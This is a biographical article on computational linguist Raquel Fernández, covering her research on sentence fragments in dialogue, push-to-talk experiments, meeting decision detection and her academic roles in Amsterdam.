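# Raquel Fernández: a career in the study of dialogue, from London to Amsterdam

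## Who is Raquel Fernández, and what did the London doctorate show about dialogue?

Raquel Fernández is Professor of Computational Linguistics and Dialogue Systems at the University of Amsterdam. Computational linguistics uses computational models to explain language and to build systems that use it. On her university homepage, she describes her interest as language processing by humans and machines, particularly how perception, social interaction and the limits of human cognition shape the way people talk. Since April 2026 she has been on extended leave at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. She began her research in London in the early 2000s by studying a much smaller problem, how a listener gets a complete message from a remark like "When?"

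### From sentences to conversations

Formal semantics is the branch of linguistics that uses logic to describe meaning. Its classic form, which owes most to the logician Richard Montague, analysed sentences one at a time, stating the conditions under which each would be true. This works badly when a sentence depends on an earlier one. In "A man came in. He sat down", we need the first sentence to know who "he" is, and therefore what would make the second sentence true. From the early 1980s, semanticists such as Irene Heim and Hans Kamp therefore treated each sentence as changing the context for the next. A few researchers later extended this idea from texts to dialogue.

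Dialogue is harder to analyse because each speaker keeps track of the conversation separately. The two versions can drift apart, so people spend part of their talk checking that they still match. They also leave out most of what a grammar book would require. Fernández opened her doctoral thesis, *Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue* (Fernández Rovira, 2006), with a conversation from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English. Someone asks how long a man has been living in a churchyard. The reply is "four or five years". The first speaker repeats those words as a question, hears "Yes, yes", and a little later settles on "Five years." The speakers follow this easily, but a theory that gives meanings only to full sentences can explain very little of it.

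Linguists call such remarks non-sentential utterances. They convey a complete message in context, usually a statement or a question, without being full sentences. The thesis is about how to sort them, how to work out what they mean, and how to get a computer to do the sorting.

### Barcelona and London

Fernández says she came to this subject by chance. In an undated interview with the University of Amsterdam, she said she chose a philology degree mainly for the literature and became interested in the scientific study of language along the way. The linguistics she learned in Barcelona dealt with isolated sentences, which students parsed and analysed for semantic relations. Sergi Balari introduced her to computational linguistics there and, according to her thesis acknowledgements, supported her move to London in 2001.

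At King's College London she met Jonathan Ginzburg, who worked on dialogue and became her supervisor. She told the interviewer that this exposed her to the view that studying sentences in isolation is perhaps too abstract, since people use language mostly to talk to each other. Ginzburg had already built a theory of conversational context around the question under discussion, which is the question a conversation is addressing at a given moment. His 2001 book with Ivan Sag used this idea to interpret several kinds of fragment, and her thesis starts from that work.

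Two other colleagues clearly influenced the work. Matthew Purver, a member of the same research group, wrote two papers with her in 2003 and 2004 on utterances as instructions for updating the context, an idea that became the core of her formal analysis. Shalom Lappin and Ginzburg co-wrote the papers on automatic classification with her. She spent four and a half years at King's and finished writing in Berlin, after the University of Potsdam had hired her.

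### How a fragment gets its meaning

The simplest case is a short answer. In one corpus example a speaker asks "Who's making the decisions?" and the reply is "The fund manager." The reply names a person and does nothing else, yet the listener learns a fact. Fernández Rovira, following Ginzburg and Sag, gets from one to the other in three steps:

1. Treat the question as a function, a statement with a gap in it: λx.MakeDecision(x), or "x is making the decisions", with x still open. This is now the question under discussion.
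2. Take the content of the fragment, which is just an individual. Call it fm.
3. Apply the function to the individual, which fills the gap: (λx.MakeDecision(x))(fm) = MakeDecision(fm). The fund manager is making the decisions.

All the missing material comes from the question. The method also works when nobody has asked the right question aloud. Suppose the first speaker had asked "Is the president making the decisions?" and the answer was again "The fund manager." That question has no gap, so the listener has to create one by removing "the president", which gives "Who is making the decisions?" The three steps then apply as before. Fernández calls this kind of reply a helpful rejection, because it rejects the first speaker's suggestion and supplies the right alternative.

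Short questions work in a similar way. After "A student phoned", the context contains the claim that some student phoned. A listener who asks "Who?" turns "some student" into a gap, which gives the question "Which student phoned?"

None of this helps unless the listener knows which kind of fragment it is, and the words alone are often not enough to tell. "On the table" is a short answer after "Where did you leave it?" but most likely a helpful rejection after "Should I put it back on the shelf?" After "I think I put it er..." it completes the other person's sentence. After "I left it on the table" it is an acknowledgement or a request for confirmation, depending on whether the speaker's voice rises.

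The context also has to contain more than meanings. The answer to "Whose bike did you ride?" can be "Leo's" but not "Leo", so the grammatical form of the question still matters when the answer comes. Exact wording can matter too. If someone says that Leo lent them a bike, a listener who replies "Leo?" may be asking who Leo is. The listener can't ask that by replying "Your neighbour?", even if Leo is the neighbour, because that would be asking whether he is.

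### The grammar and the protocols

Fernández wrote her grammar in Type Theory with Records so that it could handle form and meaning together. The framework extends the work of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, and Robin Cooper had begun to adapt it for linguistics. A record is a set of labelled slots with something in each. A record type specifies which slots a record must have and what sort of thing belongs in them. For "A spy procrastinates", the type has slots for an individual, a proof that this individual is a spy, and a proof that the same individual procrastinates. The sentence is true if some record fits the type.

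Slots can hold sounds, syntactic categories and meanings, as well as the state of a conversation. An information state is a formal record of what the speakers have said and agreed so far. Fernández gave it three main slots: the shared facts, an ordered list of questions under discussion, and the latest utterance. Each type of utterance is a function that takes the current information state, if it contains what the utterance needs, and returns the type of the next state. "Mhm", in its weakest use, adds to the shared facts only that the other person made the assertion. If it also signals agreement, it adds the content of the assertion too. The function for a short answer applies only when a "who" or "what" question is first on the list.

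Fernández's grammar is attractive because it uses a single notation for both what an utterance means and how it changes the conversation. Her earlier attempt had needed to combine two formalisms, and other work at the time handled changes to the conversation in a separate component. However, she gave no analysis of four of her fifteen classes. These include fragments that finish someone else's sentence, which would require a grammar that works word by word.

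Fernández's analysis ranks fragments by how much context they need. "Mhm" and "Okay?" need only the latest utterance. "Yes" and "probably" need the list of questions, because a speaker can return to a question after a detour. Short answers also need the grammatical form of the question word, and for helpful rejections the listener has to construct part of the context. Fernández pointed to a study by Ginzburg and Kolliakou in which English- and Greek-speaking children acquired short answers before clarification questions. This order fits the ranking, which is encouraging, but the study bears on only a few of the classes.

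In joint work with Ulle Endriss, Fernández also ranked dialogue protocols, the conventions about which moves may follow which, by how much memory a machine would need to apply them.

- If only the previous move matters, it needs almost none. After a proposal, the other party may accept it, reject it or make a counter-proposal, whatever happened earlier.
- A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, can also count up to a limit. It could let a telephone system ask a caller to repeat something three times and then pass the call to a human operator.
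- Nested questions need more. A customer asks for a bottle of beer, the seller asks "Are you twenty one?", the customer says no, and the seller says no. The answers come in the reverse order of the questions, so the machine has to pile the questions up and deal with the top one first. With no limit on the depth of the pile (a "stack"), this is a pushdown automaton, which is strictly more powerful than a finite one.
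- To check that everyone in a meeting has accepted a claim, the machine has to look back through a list of earlier moves. A finite automaton with an unrestricted list is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard model of general computation.

The hierarchy is better read as a description of what a dialogue system has to keep track of than as proof that human conversation needs unlimited memory. Fernández herself noted that people rarely nest questions more than a few levels deep, and a finite automaton can handle any fixed limit, though it may be large and clumsy. The hierarchy roughly matches the ranking of fragments, with acknowledgements at the bottom and answers to questions asked before a detour higher up, because they require a stack.

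### Counting fragments in real conversation

Fernández drew up the fifteen classes of fragments from ten transcripts in the British National Corpus and then tested them on different ones. Fernández, Ginzburg and Lappin (2007) reported the full results in *Classifying Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue*. They took 200 consecutive speaker turns from each of 54 files, which ranged from casual chat to medical consultations. The sample contained 14,315 sentences, of which 1,299 (9%) were fragments. The classes covered all but 16 of these (98.8%), and most of the exceptions came from passages that were not fully intelligible in the transcript.

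| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain acknowledgement | 599 | "Mhm." |
| Short answer | 188 | "My Aunty Peggy." (to "Who's that?") |
| Plain affirmative answer | 105 | "Yes." |
| Repeated acknowledgement | 86 | "Ellenthorpe." (on hearing the name of the place) |
| Clarification ellipsis | 82 | "Two people?" |
| Plain rejection | 49 | "No." |
| Factual modifier | 27 | "Oh great!" |
| Repeated affirmative answer | 26 | "Very loud, yes." |
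| Helpful rejection | 24 | "No, Mrs. Billy." |
| Check question | 22 | "Okay?" |
| Sluice (a bare question word) | 21 | "Who?" |
| Filler | 18 | "Maxwell." (finishing another's sentence) |
| Bare modifier phrase | 15 | "With the same showers!" |
| Propositional modifier | 11 | "Probably not." |
| Conjunct | 10 | "And section engineer." |

Fernández annotated the whole sample herself, so the labels rest mainly on one person's judgement. As a check, two non-experts labelled 50 of the fragments, and agreement among the three had a kappa of 0.76 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That is decent, but 50 fragments spread over fifteen classes leave only a handful for each of the rarer ones. The 9% also depends on definitions, since Fernández left out greetings and interrupted sentences. Most other counts from those years fell between 8% and 11%, but one by David Schlangen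 reached 19.4%.

The most useful finding for the theory was how far fragments were from the sentences they depended on. About 87% of fragments depended on the sentence immediately before them, but over 44% of short answers reached further back, and about a quarter of short answers reached back four sentences or more. The answers in this last group all came from conversations with more than two people, often a class or training session where a tutor asks one question and the participants answer in turn. A system that stored only the last utterance could not interpret such answers, which is good evidence for keeping a list of open questions.

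A separate study used Purver's search tool to find 5,343 sluices in the corpus. Three annotators labelled a sample of 665. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.59, or 0.71 for the two who knew the material best), but the patterns were strong. In about two thirds of the "What?" cases, the listener had missed the whole utterance. "Who?" mostly meant that the listener did not know whom the speaker meant, and "Why?" was usually a plain request for more information.

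### Teaching a program to tell them apart

Fernández and colleagues then trained four standard machine-learning programs to assign fragments to classes. They described each fragment with nine features: four about the fragment itself (such as whether it contains a "yes" or "no" word), three about the utterance before it, and two about the overlap between them. They evaluated the programs by F-score, which combines the proportion of a program's assignments to a class that are correct with the proportion of that class's fragments it finds. They reported F-scores as percentages and averaged them across classes, weighting each class by its size.

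Their main result, about 87%, covers thirteen of the fifteen classes. The researchers kept only the 1,123 fragments that depended on the sentence just before. They then removed the plain acknowledgements, which made up more than half of these and looked easy, and the check questions, which use much the same words. That left 527 fragments by their count (the class totals add up to 526). When they put both classes back in a later run, the score rose to around 92%. The lower figure is more informative because much of the higher score comes from acknowledgements such as "mhm".

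A baseline that always guessed "short answer" scored under 7%. A decision tree of four rules, using only the features of the fragment itself, scored 62% and was close to perfect on sluices and on one-word comments such as "great". Adding information about the previous utterance raised the score to 78%, and the two overlap features accounted for the remaining improvement. So a fair number of fragments could be identified by their wording alone, and the further gains came from context.

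The programs clearly failed on helpful rejections, with the best of the four scoring 40% and another only 10%. One reason was that they had just 18 examples to learn from. Another was that their features compared words and grammatical patterns, whereas a listener recognises a correction because its meaning contrasts with what came before. The grammar also ranks helpful rejections among the classes that need the most context. "Yeah" caused a different problem once the acknowledgements were back in, since it can either answer a question or merely show that someone is listening.

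Such a classifier has limits. Someone had already picked out the fragments by hand, and finding them automatically is hard. Schlangen's attempt reached an F-score of 42%. The corpus also didn't mark intonation, which often distinguishes a question from an acknowledgement. And labelling a fragment is only the first step in working out what it means. SHARDS, a program Fernández developed with Ginzburg, Lappin and others, could carry out the next step for a few classes, including short answers and sluices.

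Nine years later, Dragone and Lison (2016), in *Classification and Resolution of Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue*, rebuilt the classifier on all fifteen classes. To improve it, they added 23 features and labelled 100 new fragments, selected by the program as those it classified with the least certainty. With the learning method that gained most, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.7%. This small but statistically significant improvement required both changes. They also cited a criticism by Raghu and colleagues, who had found follow-up questions that do not fit the fifteen classes well.

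Of the 100 new fragments, 21 were helpful rejections, more than the original training data had contained. The F-score for that class rose from 0.13 to 0.36, still by far the lowest of any class. Dragone and Lison illustrated the difficulty with an example in which one speaker mentions that a man was born in 1950 and the other says "Fifteen." Recognizing this as a correction to 1915 requires information about what the two numbers refer to, which matching words or word classes can't provide.

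## What did the research posts in Potsdam and Stanford add?

Manfred Stede and David Schlangen hired Fernández as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Potsdam before she had finished her thesis, and she thanked them in its acknowledgements for taking the risk. She had worked from other people's recordings in London, but in Potsdam she could bring speakers into a lab, change one condition and see how it affected their conversation. She later helped build software for office meetings at Stanford.

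Fernández spent four and a half years in London from 2001, which would put her arrival in Potsdam between mid-2005 and mid-2006. She told the University of Amsterdam that she spent two years in Potsdam, and her 2007 papers on the experiment there still list a Potsdam address. By June 2008 she was publishing from Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI). She was still there on 6 August, when she invited applications for a post in the same group (Fernandez, 2008, *Research Position at Stanford CSLI*). She moved to Amsterdam before the end of that year, with a Dutch grant she had won while in California. The Stanford post therefore probably lasted about a year, and hardly more than a year and a half.

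### Puzzles by walkie-talkie

Dialogue systems of the time could not reliably tell when a person had finished speaking, so some waited for a pause and others used push-to-talk, where the user holds down a button while speaking. Push-to-talk is unnatural because only one person can speak at a time. Grounding is the process by which speakers make sure they have understood each other, and in ordinary talk much of it happens while the other person is still speaking, through a quick "mhm" or an interruption. Theories of grounding, especially those of the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues, predicted that people who could not do this would make more mistakes and take longer. Earlier experiments had confirmed this for people talking to a tape recorder, who got no feedback at all. Push-to-talk is a milder restriction because the reply still comes as soon as the speaker finishes.

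Fernández and Schlangen tested it with Tatjana Lucht and, at first, Kepa Rodríguez. They put 20 German speakers in 10 pairs. One member of each pair had the solution to a Pentomino puzzle, in which twelve differently shaped pieces fill an outline. The other sat in a separate room with the empty outline and the loose pieces, all the same colour. The first person explained where each piece went, in a fixed order and without seeing the board. Five pairs talked freely over headsets, as on the telephone. The other five used walkie-talkies, which beeped when the other speaker released the button.

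The team published a first report in 2006, *Interaction in Task-Oriented Human-Human Dialogue*, by Fernández, Lucht and colleagues, and a fuller analysis in 2007, *Push-to-talk ain’t always bad!*, by Fernández, Schlangen and Lucht. The main averages were:

| Measure | Free turn-taking | Walkie-talkie | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to finish | 19.8 | 18.7 | No |
| Words per conversation | 3,540 | 2,253.6 | Yes |
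| Turns per conversation | 328 | 115 | Yes |
| Words per turn | 11.3 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Words per description of a piece or place | 14.2 | 19.8 | Borderline |
| Error score (0 to 36) | 11.2 | 5.8 | No |

The walkie-talkie pairs used 36% fewer words and took about the same time. To see what they had left out, the researchers labelled each utterance with its dialogue act, meaning its function in the conversation, such as asking, proposing or agreeing. Positive feedback such as "mhm" made up 33.8% of the acts in free conversation but 25.7% over the walkie-talkies. Clarification requests kept about the same share (15.2% and 16.5%), although their number fell from 361 to 161 because there was less talk. When people have to press a button to speak, they seem to confirm less often that all is well but still ask when something is unclear. Speakers can therefore manage with fewer plain acknowledgements,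 which had been by far the most common fragments in Fernández's London sample.

In 2006 the team could not satisfactorily explain why the restriction did so little harm. In a follow-up paper a year later, *Referring under Restricted Interactivity Conditions*, Fernández, Lucht and Schlangen explained that the walkie-talkie pairs described things more carefully the first time. First descriptions of a location averaged 13.6 words over the walkie-talkies and 8.7 in free conversation. The walkie-talkie pairs also worked in a more orderly way, switching between identifying a piece and placing it an average of 1.2 times per piece, compared with 2 for the pairs who talked freely.

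With an open line, the partners often built a description together. In one exchange, the first speaker began "It looks kind of a bit like", the second suggested an inverted L with an extra bit, and the first settled on a duck. Such exchanges are laborious with a walkie-talkie, so it makes sense to put more effort into the opening description.

The error scores fit this explanation. Fernández and colleagues filmed the board and scored each piece from 0 (placed correctly, with no need to return to it) to 3 (placed wrongly, with an explicit repair later). Across all ten pairs, those who gave longer descriptions tended to make fewer errors (correlation −0.7), as did those who spent a larger share of their time on the first six pieces (−0.69). One walkie-talkie pair spent more than eight minutes on those six and scored 0, while a pair with an open line spent less than three minutes and scored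 16.

This is plausible but far from proven. Nobody told any of the pairs to be careful, so the ones who gave long descriptions may have been better at the task. The bigger problem is that the experiment had only five pairs per condition, so finding no significant difference in time doesn't show that there is none. Push-to-talk could easily shorten or lengthen the task by a couple of minutes without the test detecting it. Even the error scores did not differ significantly, though one average was nearly double the other. There is much better evidence that push-to-talk changed how people talked, with fewer words and fewer but longer turns.

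The researchers called the first study exploratory and limited their conclusion to "some tasks". Planning helps when someone describes odd shapes to a person who can't see them, but other kinds of conversation may depend more on quick reactions.

### Finding decisions in meetings

Matthew Purver, her former colleague in London, was already at CSLI. In April 2007 he had advertised jobs there with Stanley Peters, to start around June, with group decision-making among the topics (Purver 2007, *Research Positions at Stanford CSLI*). Fernández may well have taken one of these jobs. She joined a dialogue group of about fifteen people, where she worked with Purver, Peters, Matthew Frampton and Patrick Ehlen on software to find decisions in recorded meetings.

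Fernández told the University of Amsterdam that the work had "an applied focus". As in London, it involved labelling utterances by hand and training classifiers on them, but the Stanford program had to find the relevant utterances itself in whole meetings, where very little of the talk concerned a decision.

People also rarely make a decision in a single sentence. Fernández, Frampton and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue*, gave an example in which members of a design team ask whether they need a backup. One suggests they "could just go for the kinetic energy". Others say "Yeah", and somebody sums up with "Okay, fully kinetic energy." The researchers distinguished three roles in such discussions:

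- **Issue:** an utterance that raises the matter to be decided, here the questions about a backup.
- **Resolution:** an utterance that contains the decision, either when someone first proposes it or when someone restates it.
- **Agreement:** an utterance that accepts the decision, such as "Yeah". The summing-up counts as both a resolution and an agreement.

They used 17 meetings from the AMI Meeting Corpus, a public collection of recordings. In each meeting, four people played members of a company's design team for about half an hour. Only 4.3% of the 15,680 utterances had any of the three roles. Two of the researchers labelled the utterances, and their agreement on the two meetings they both labelled was reasonable (kappa between 0.63 and 0.73).

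The classifier worked in two stages:

1. Separate classifiers examined each utterance, one for each role (with proposals and restatements treated separately). Each gave a yes or no and a measure of confidence.
2. A further classifier took these results over a stretch of about 25 utterances and judged whether the stretch was a decision discussion. It could also cancel labels from the first stage that did not fit the pattern around them.

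The second stage matters because a "yeah" can occur anywhere in a meeting, but is much better evidence of a decision when it follows an issue and a proposal. For comparison, the researchers trained a "flat" classifier, which ignored the roles and judged only whether an utterance was related to a decision. They trained on 16 meetings at a time, tested on the remaining one, and scored the results in 30-second windows.

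| Classifier | Share of decision windows found | Share of flagged windows that were right | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Two-stage, same word features | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Two-stage, best version | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Best version without agreements | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is the fairest measure of what the two stages added, since both classifiers used the same information about words. The best version, which scored 0.58, also used the length and timing of utterances and the identity and role of the speaker. The researchers chose these features through trial runs and did not mention using separate meetings for them, so 0.58 may be slightly too high. Even so, more than half of the windows this version flagged contained no decision discussion.

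The last row of the table is the most interesting given the London work. An agreement like "Yeah" contains nothing worth putting in the minutes, but it helped the program find the more informative utterances around it. Leaving out the agreement class lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.52.

A working system would have to use automatic transcripts. The speech recogniser got roughly a quarter of the words wrong, and the best score fell to 0.51. Fernández and colleagues called the method rather robust because this drop was not statistically significant. That seems generous, for the same reason as in the Potsdam experiment. The flat classifier scored 0.50 on the automatic transcripts, so the two-stage method's lead was small, though statistically significant.

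Pei-Yun Hsueh and Johanna Moore had reported an F-score of 0.35 on the same corpus in 2007, but that score is not directly comparable with the Stanford researchers' 0.58. Hsueh and Moore looked for individual utterances, with a margin of 20 seconds either side, while the 0.58 is for 30-second windows. They also defined their target differently, counting an utterance if it appeared in a summary of the meeting and supported one of the decisions listed in a second summary. Only 12.22% of the utterances that the Stanford researchers labelled were also on Hsueh and Moore's list, and for agreements the overlap was about 1.5%.

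The closest to a direct comparison is the score for finding individual proposals, 0.38 under the same 20-second rule. That is only slightly above 0.35, and the labels still differ. The choice of labels matters a lot. When the Stanford researchers trained their flat classifier on Hsueh and Moore's labels, it scored 0.34 by windows, compared with 0.50 on their own labels. That gap is three times the gain from the second stage, and they could not fully explain it.

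### CALO and the origin of Siri

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for this work as part of CALO, the "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". SRI International, a research institute in California, led the project from 2003. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* describes a five-year, $150 million effort with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. DARPA originally wanted to help military commanders and their staff manage information. According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), the agency asked for an office assistant because office work was the one thing all the teams knew well.

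The decision detector became a component of CALO's Meeting Assistant, described in *The CALO Meeting Assistant System* (Tur, Stolcke and colleagues, 2010), which Fernández co-wrote. The system recorded each participant through a laptop and showed a live transcript. After the meeting, it made a more accurate transcript, searched this for topics, decisions and tasks, and emailed everyone a link to the results. It highlighted its suggestions according to its confidence in them. Users could correct or delete them, and the developers could use these corrections to retrain the classifiers.

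Some of the remaining difficulties resembled those in the thesis. Finding where someone took on a task was easier than stating what the task was, because speakers left words out or referred back to things they had already mentioned. Task owners were also hard to identify, since people say "I" or "you" far more often than they use a name. Using hand-prepared data, Tur and colleagues could tell in 75% of cases whether "you" meant nobody in particular, several people or one specific person, and in the last case which person. That version also used where people were looking, which the actual Meeting Assistant could not process.

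Fernández told the University of Amsterdam that the same project, CALO, ultimately led to the development of Siri "by a team at Apple". Siri did grow out of CALO, but it began at SRI. According to SRI's *Siri*, the institute set up a separate company, Siri, Inc., in 2007 to bring the technology to consumers. Apple bought the company in April 2010 and released Siri with the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Xconomy reports that SRI combined CALO's office assistant with the findings of Vanguard, an internal study which had concluded that data services on mobile phones were too hard to use.

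There is no sign that the Stanford decision detector was used in Siri. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* lists the Meeting Assistant and Siri as separate offshoots of CALO, and Siri, Inc. already existed when Fernández and her colleagues presented their detector in June 2008.

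## What positions has Fernández held in Amsterdam and in the wider field?

Fernández came to Amsterdam in 2008 on a temporary grant and became a full professor fourteen years later. She works at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), which belongs to both the Faculty of Science and the Faculty of Humanities. According to the ILLC's *Self-Evaluation Report 2018–2023*, it goes back to an institute that the logician E.W. Beth founded in the 1950s, and it took its present form in 1991. The ILLC was an obvious place for her because one of its traditional subjects is dynamic semantics, which her thesis had built on and which treats the meaning of a sentence as the way it changes the context.

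### From a temporary grant to a chair

Four grants from the Dutch Research Council helped her career along:

- The Veni is for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. Fernández won hers while she was at Stanford.
- Meervoud encouraged universities to appoint more women scientists to permanent posts. She told the University of Amsterdam that this grant was part of the reason she could stay.
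- The Vidi lets experienced researchers develop their own line of work and hire people for it. She received hers in 2015 for a project called "Asymmetry in Conversation", on conversations between people who differ in ability or social position, such as parents and young children.
- Aspasia gives universities money to promote women who have done well in the council's grant competitions. Fernández lists this grant on her homepage without a date, so it is unclear which promotion it went with.

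The Meervoud grant may have mattered most of the four, since a Veni lasts only a few years and she had already moved between three countries since her doctorate. She was an associate professor by the time she learned she had won a European Research Council grant. According to the University of Amsterdam, she became full professor on 1 August 2022, with a chair in Computational Linguistics and Dialogue Systems.

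### The inaugural lecture

New professors in the Netherlands give a public lecture, often some months after they start. Fernández gave hers, "Language Use in Humans and Machines", on 13 June 2023 in the Lutheran church that serves as the university's main hall. Floris Roelofsen, a professor of formal semantics at the ILLC, also lectured that afternoon, on how language research could benefit society as well as business.

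The University of Amsterdam's *The possibilities of linguistics* (2023) presented her lecture as two questions: how theories from linguistics and cognitive science can improve artificial intelligence systems, and what people can learn about their own linguistic skills from those systems' abilities and weaknesses.

Fernández gave a talk with the same title that November at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan. According to the abstract in OIST's *TSVP Talk "Language Use in Humans and Machines" by Raquel Fernandez*, the first part dealt with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. She planned to show that they can help predict and explain how long people take to read something and how acceptable they find an utterance. In the second part, she compared human intuitions with what models trained on both images and text had learned about meaning,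 and described unfinished work on how the brain represents meaning.

The June lecture probably covered some of the same research. In London, Fernández had used programs to automate a classification she had worked out by hand. Her second question gives programs a larger role, as a source of evidence about people. It is also the harder of the two, because a model can predict how long someone takes to read a sentence without reading it as a person does.

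### The Dialogue Modelling Group

Fernández leads the Dialogue Modelling Group at the ILLC. In the University of Amsterdam's *Making digital language technologies even better* (2025), she summed up its main subject as "language in context", meaning language together with other information, such as what the speakers can see. The Dialogue Modelling Group lists a wide range of topics:

- the meaning of words and sentences, and how people use them in context
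- visually grounded language, which connects words with images
- conversational systems, and how they might learn from interaction
- uncertainty in understanding and producing language
- how language varies and changes within communities
- the safety of conversational AI

A talk Fernández gave in 2020, "Language is for Communication", makes it clearer what these positions have in common. In the announcement, *Keynote talk by Raquel Fernández*, she described social interaction in specific contexts as "the ideal setup" for developing models of language, which is close to the view she had taken up in London.

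The group's list of former members, which it describes as incomplete, shows where people went next:

| Former member | Role and years | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Noble | Master's student, 2014–2016 | Doctorate, University of Gothenburg |
| Julian Schlöder | Doctoral student, 2014–2018 | Postdoc, ILLC |
| Laura Aina | Master's student, 2015–2017 | Doctorate, Pompeu Fabra University (UPF), Barcelona |
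| Elia Bruni | Postdoc, 2016–2018 | Marie Curie fellow, UPF |
| Ravi Shekhar | Doctoral student, 2016–2019 | Postdoc, Queen Mary University of London |
| Marco Del Tredici | Doctoral student, 2017–2020 | Machine learning scientist, Amazon, Berlin |
| Janosch Haber | Master's student, 2018–2019 | Doctorate, Queen Mary University of London |
| Arabella Sinclair | Postdoc, 2019–2022 | Lecturer, University of Aberdeen |
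| Mario Giulianelli | Doctoral student, 2019–2023 | Postdoc, ETH Zurich |
| Ece Takmaz | Doctoral student, 2019–2024 | Postdoc, Utrecht University |
| Esam Ghaleb | Postdoc, 2022–2024 | Postdoc, Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, Nijmegen |

Only one of the eight doctoral students and postdocs went straight into industry, which is striking for a field where technology companies hire many researchers. But the list is short and incomplete, and it covers only each person's first position afterwards.

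The list also gives a rough idea of how the group grew. In 2014 the group had at least one doctoral student, Schlöder. In 2019 four doctoral students and a postdoc from the list were there for at least part of the year. An ILLC profile from 2024 names four doctoral students with Fernández as a supervisor. Anna Bavaresco was comparing models of language and vision with human judgements and brain responses. Vera Neplenbroek worked on preventing harmful output from conversational systems, Aditya Surikuchi on language models that handle sequences of images and videos, and Evgenia Ilia on uncertainty in language generators. The institute drew up the profile for a site visit and included only people taking part, so there may have been others.

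Some master's students also did publishable research. Giulianelli's master's thesis on how word meanings change won a prize from Amsterdam Data Science in 2020, and he presented a paper on the subject at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society.

### Long-term collaborators

Sandro Pezzelle has been her most frequent co-author in recent years. Pezzelle did a doctorate at the University of Trento with Raffaella Bernardi, then joined Fernández as a postdoc on DREAM, her project funded by the European Research Council. In September 2021 Pezzelle became an assistant professor at the ILLC but stayed affiliated with the group. The two have published at least seventeen papers together, the first in 2016, when Pezzelle was still in Trento. In 2020 they won a university grant to study how conversational systems could adapt to people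 of different ages.

Bernardi has collaborated with Fernández for longer. They published at least twelve papers together between 2015 and 2025, many on language and vision, and jointly supervised Shekhar, who worked in Trento. Trento was a partner for the Amsterdam group, and one of the group's most important members had trained there.

Fernández has also published again with several earlier colleagues. In 2016 she and David Schlangen, who had helped hire her in Potsdam, were again co-authors, on a public collection of recorded puzzle conversations much like the ones they had studied there. A 2025 paper on whether language models can replace human judges had twenty authors, including Fernández, Schlangen, Bernardi, Pezzelle and three former members of the group, Giulianelli, Takmaz and Ghaleb.

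Ulle Endriss, who had worked with Fernández on dialogue protocols, was already at the ILLC when she arrived. In 2013 and 2014 they published papers on how to combine the labels that different people give to the same piece of language. The problem was a natural one for Fernández, who had labelled much of her London data alone.

Fernández has pursued newer interests with more recent collaborators. She has worked with Barbara Plank mainly on uncertainty and disagreement, and with Arianna Bisazza on how language models behave in different languages. She has supervised a doctoral student with each of them. Her group built a program that finds hand gestures in videos of conversations with cognitive scientists from the Max Planck Institute in Nijmegen, where Ghaleb later went. Fernández told the University of Amsterdam that the Nijmegen researchers can now study gestures without tracking them manually.

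### Workshops and journals

Her longest commitment outside the university was to SemDial, an annual workshop series on the meaning and use of language in dialogue. It began in Munich in 1997 and brings together people from formal semantics, computational linguistics, artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience. Fernández and Schlangen were its presidents from 2008 to 2018, according to SemDial. They succeeded Massimo Poesio and were followed by Ellen Breitholtz and Julian Hough. The presidents steer the series, while local organisers run each meeting.

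The SemDial workshop came to Amsterdam in December 2013. Fernández wrote in *Event report SemDial 2013 DialDam Amsterdam* that it shared its last day with the Amsterdam Colloquium, a conference on formal semantics held every two years. Matthew Stone spoke to both audiences and argued that theories of conversation must explain how speech, gesture and action fit together. Fernández's group later began to study gesture as well.

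She has also served several times on the scientific advisory board of SIGdial, the special interest group on discourse and dialogue. SIGdial's *Business Meeting* lists an annual conference, a workshop for young researchers and student bursaries among the group's activities. Fernández had presented her fragment classifier and the Stanford decision detector at SIGdial meetings, and she co-edited the proceedings of the 2016 conference. In 2020 she and Tal Linzen edited the proceedings of the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning.

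In her University of Amsterdam biography, Fernández also lists past membership of the editorial boards of *Computational Linguistics*, which published her main paper on fragments in 2007, and *Dialogue & Discourse*, an open-access journal with close ties to SemDial. Board members typically review submissions and advise the editors.

In 2025 she was ethics co-chair of the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). Ethics chairs usually handle papers that reviewers have flagged, for example for the data they use or the harm they might cause. Unlike her earlier roles, this one was at a conference about language models in general.

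### Vice president of SIGDAT

Her most prominent office is in SIGDAT, the ACL special interest group responsible for the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the largest conferences on getting computers to process human language. SIGDAT's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025) list 4,359 attendees at the 2024 meeting in Miami and 13,797 voting members. Under the group's draft constitution, membership is free and open to any ACL member and to anyone who has attended a SIGDAT event in the past three years.

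The members elect a new vice president-elect each year. According to that draft, in SIGDAT's *2009Q1 Reports* (2009), this person becomes vice president after a year and president a year later, without another election. Their main duty throughout is to plan and oversee the conference held in their year as president. The vice president and president also lead special projects and share the administrative work.

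The president has less power than the title suggests. The four officers make major decisions, such as who chairs the conference and where it takes place, by a joint vote with an advisory board. All past presidents and programme chairs may sit on the board, so its members can easily outnumber the officers.

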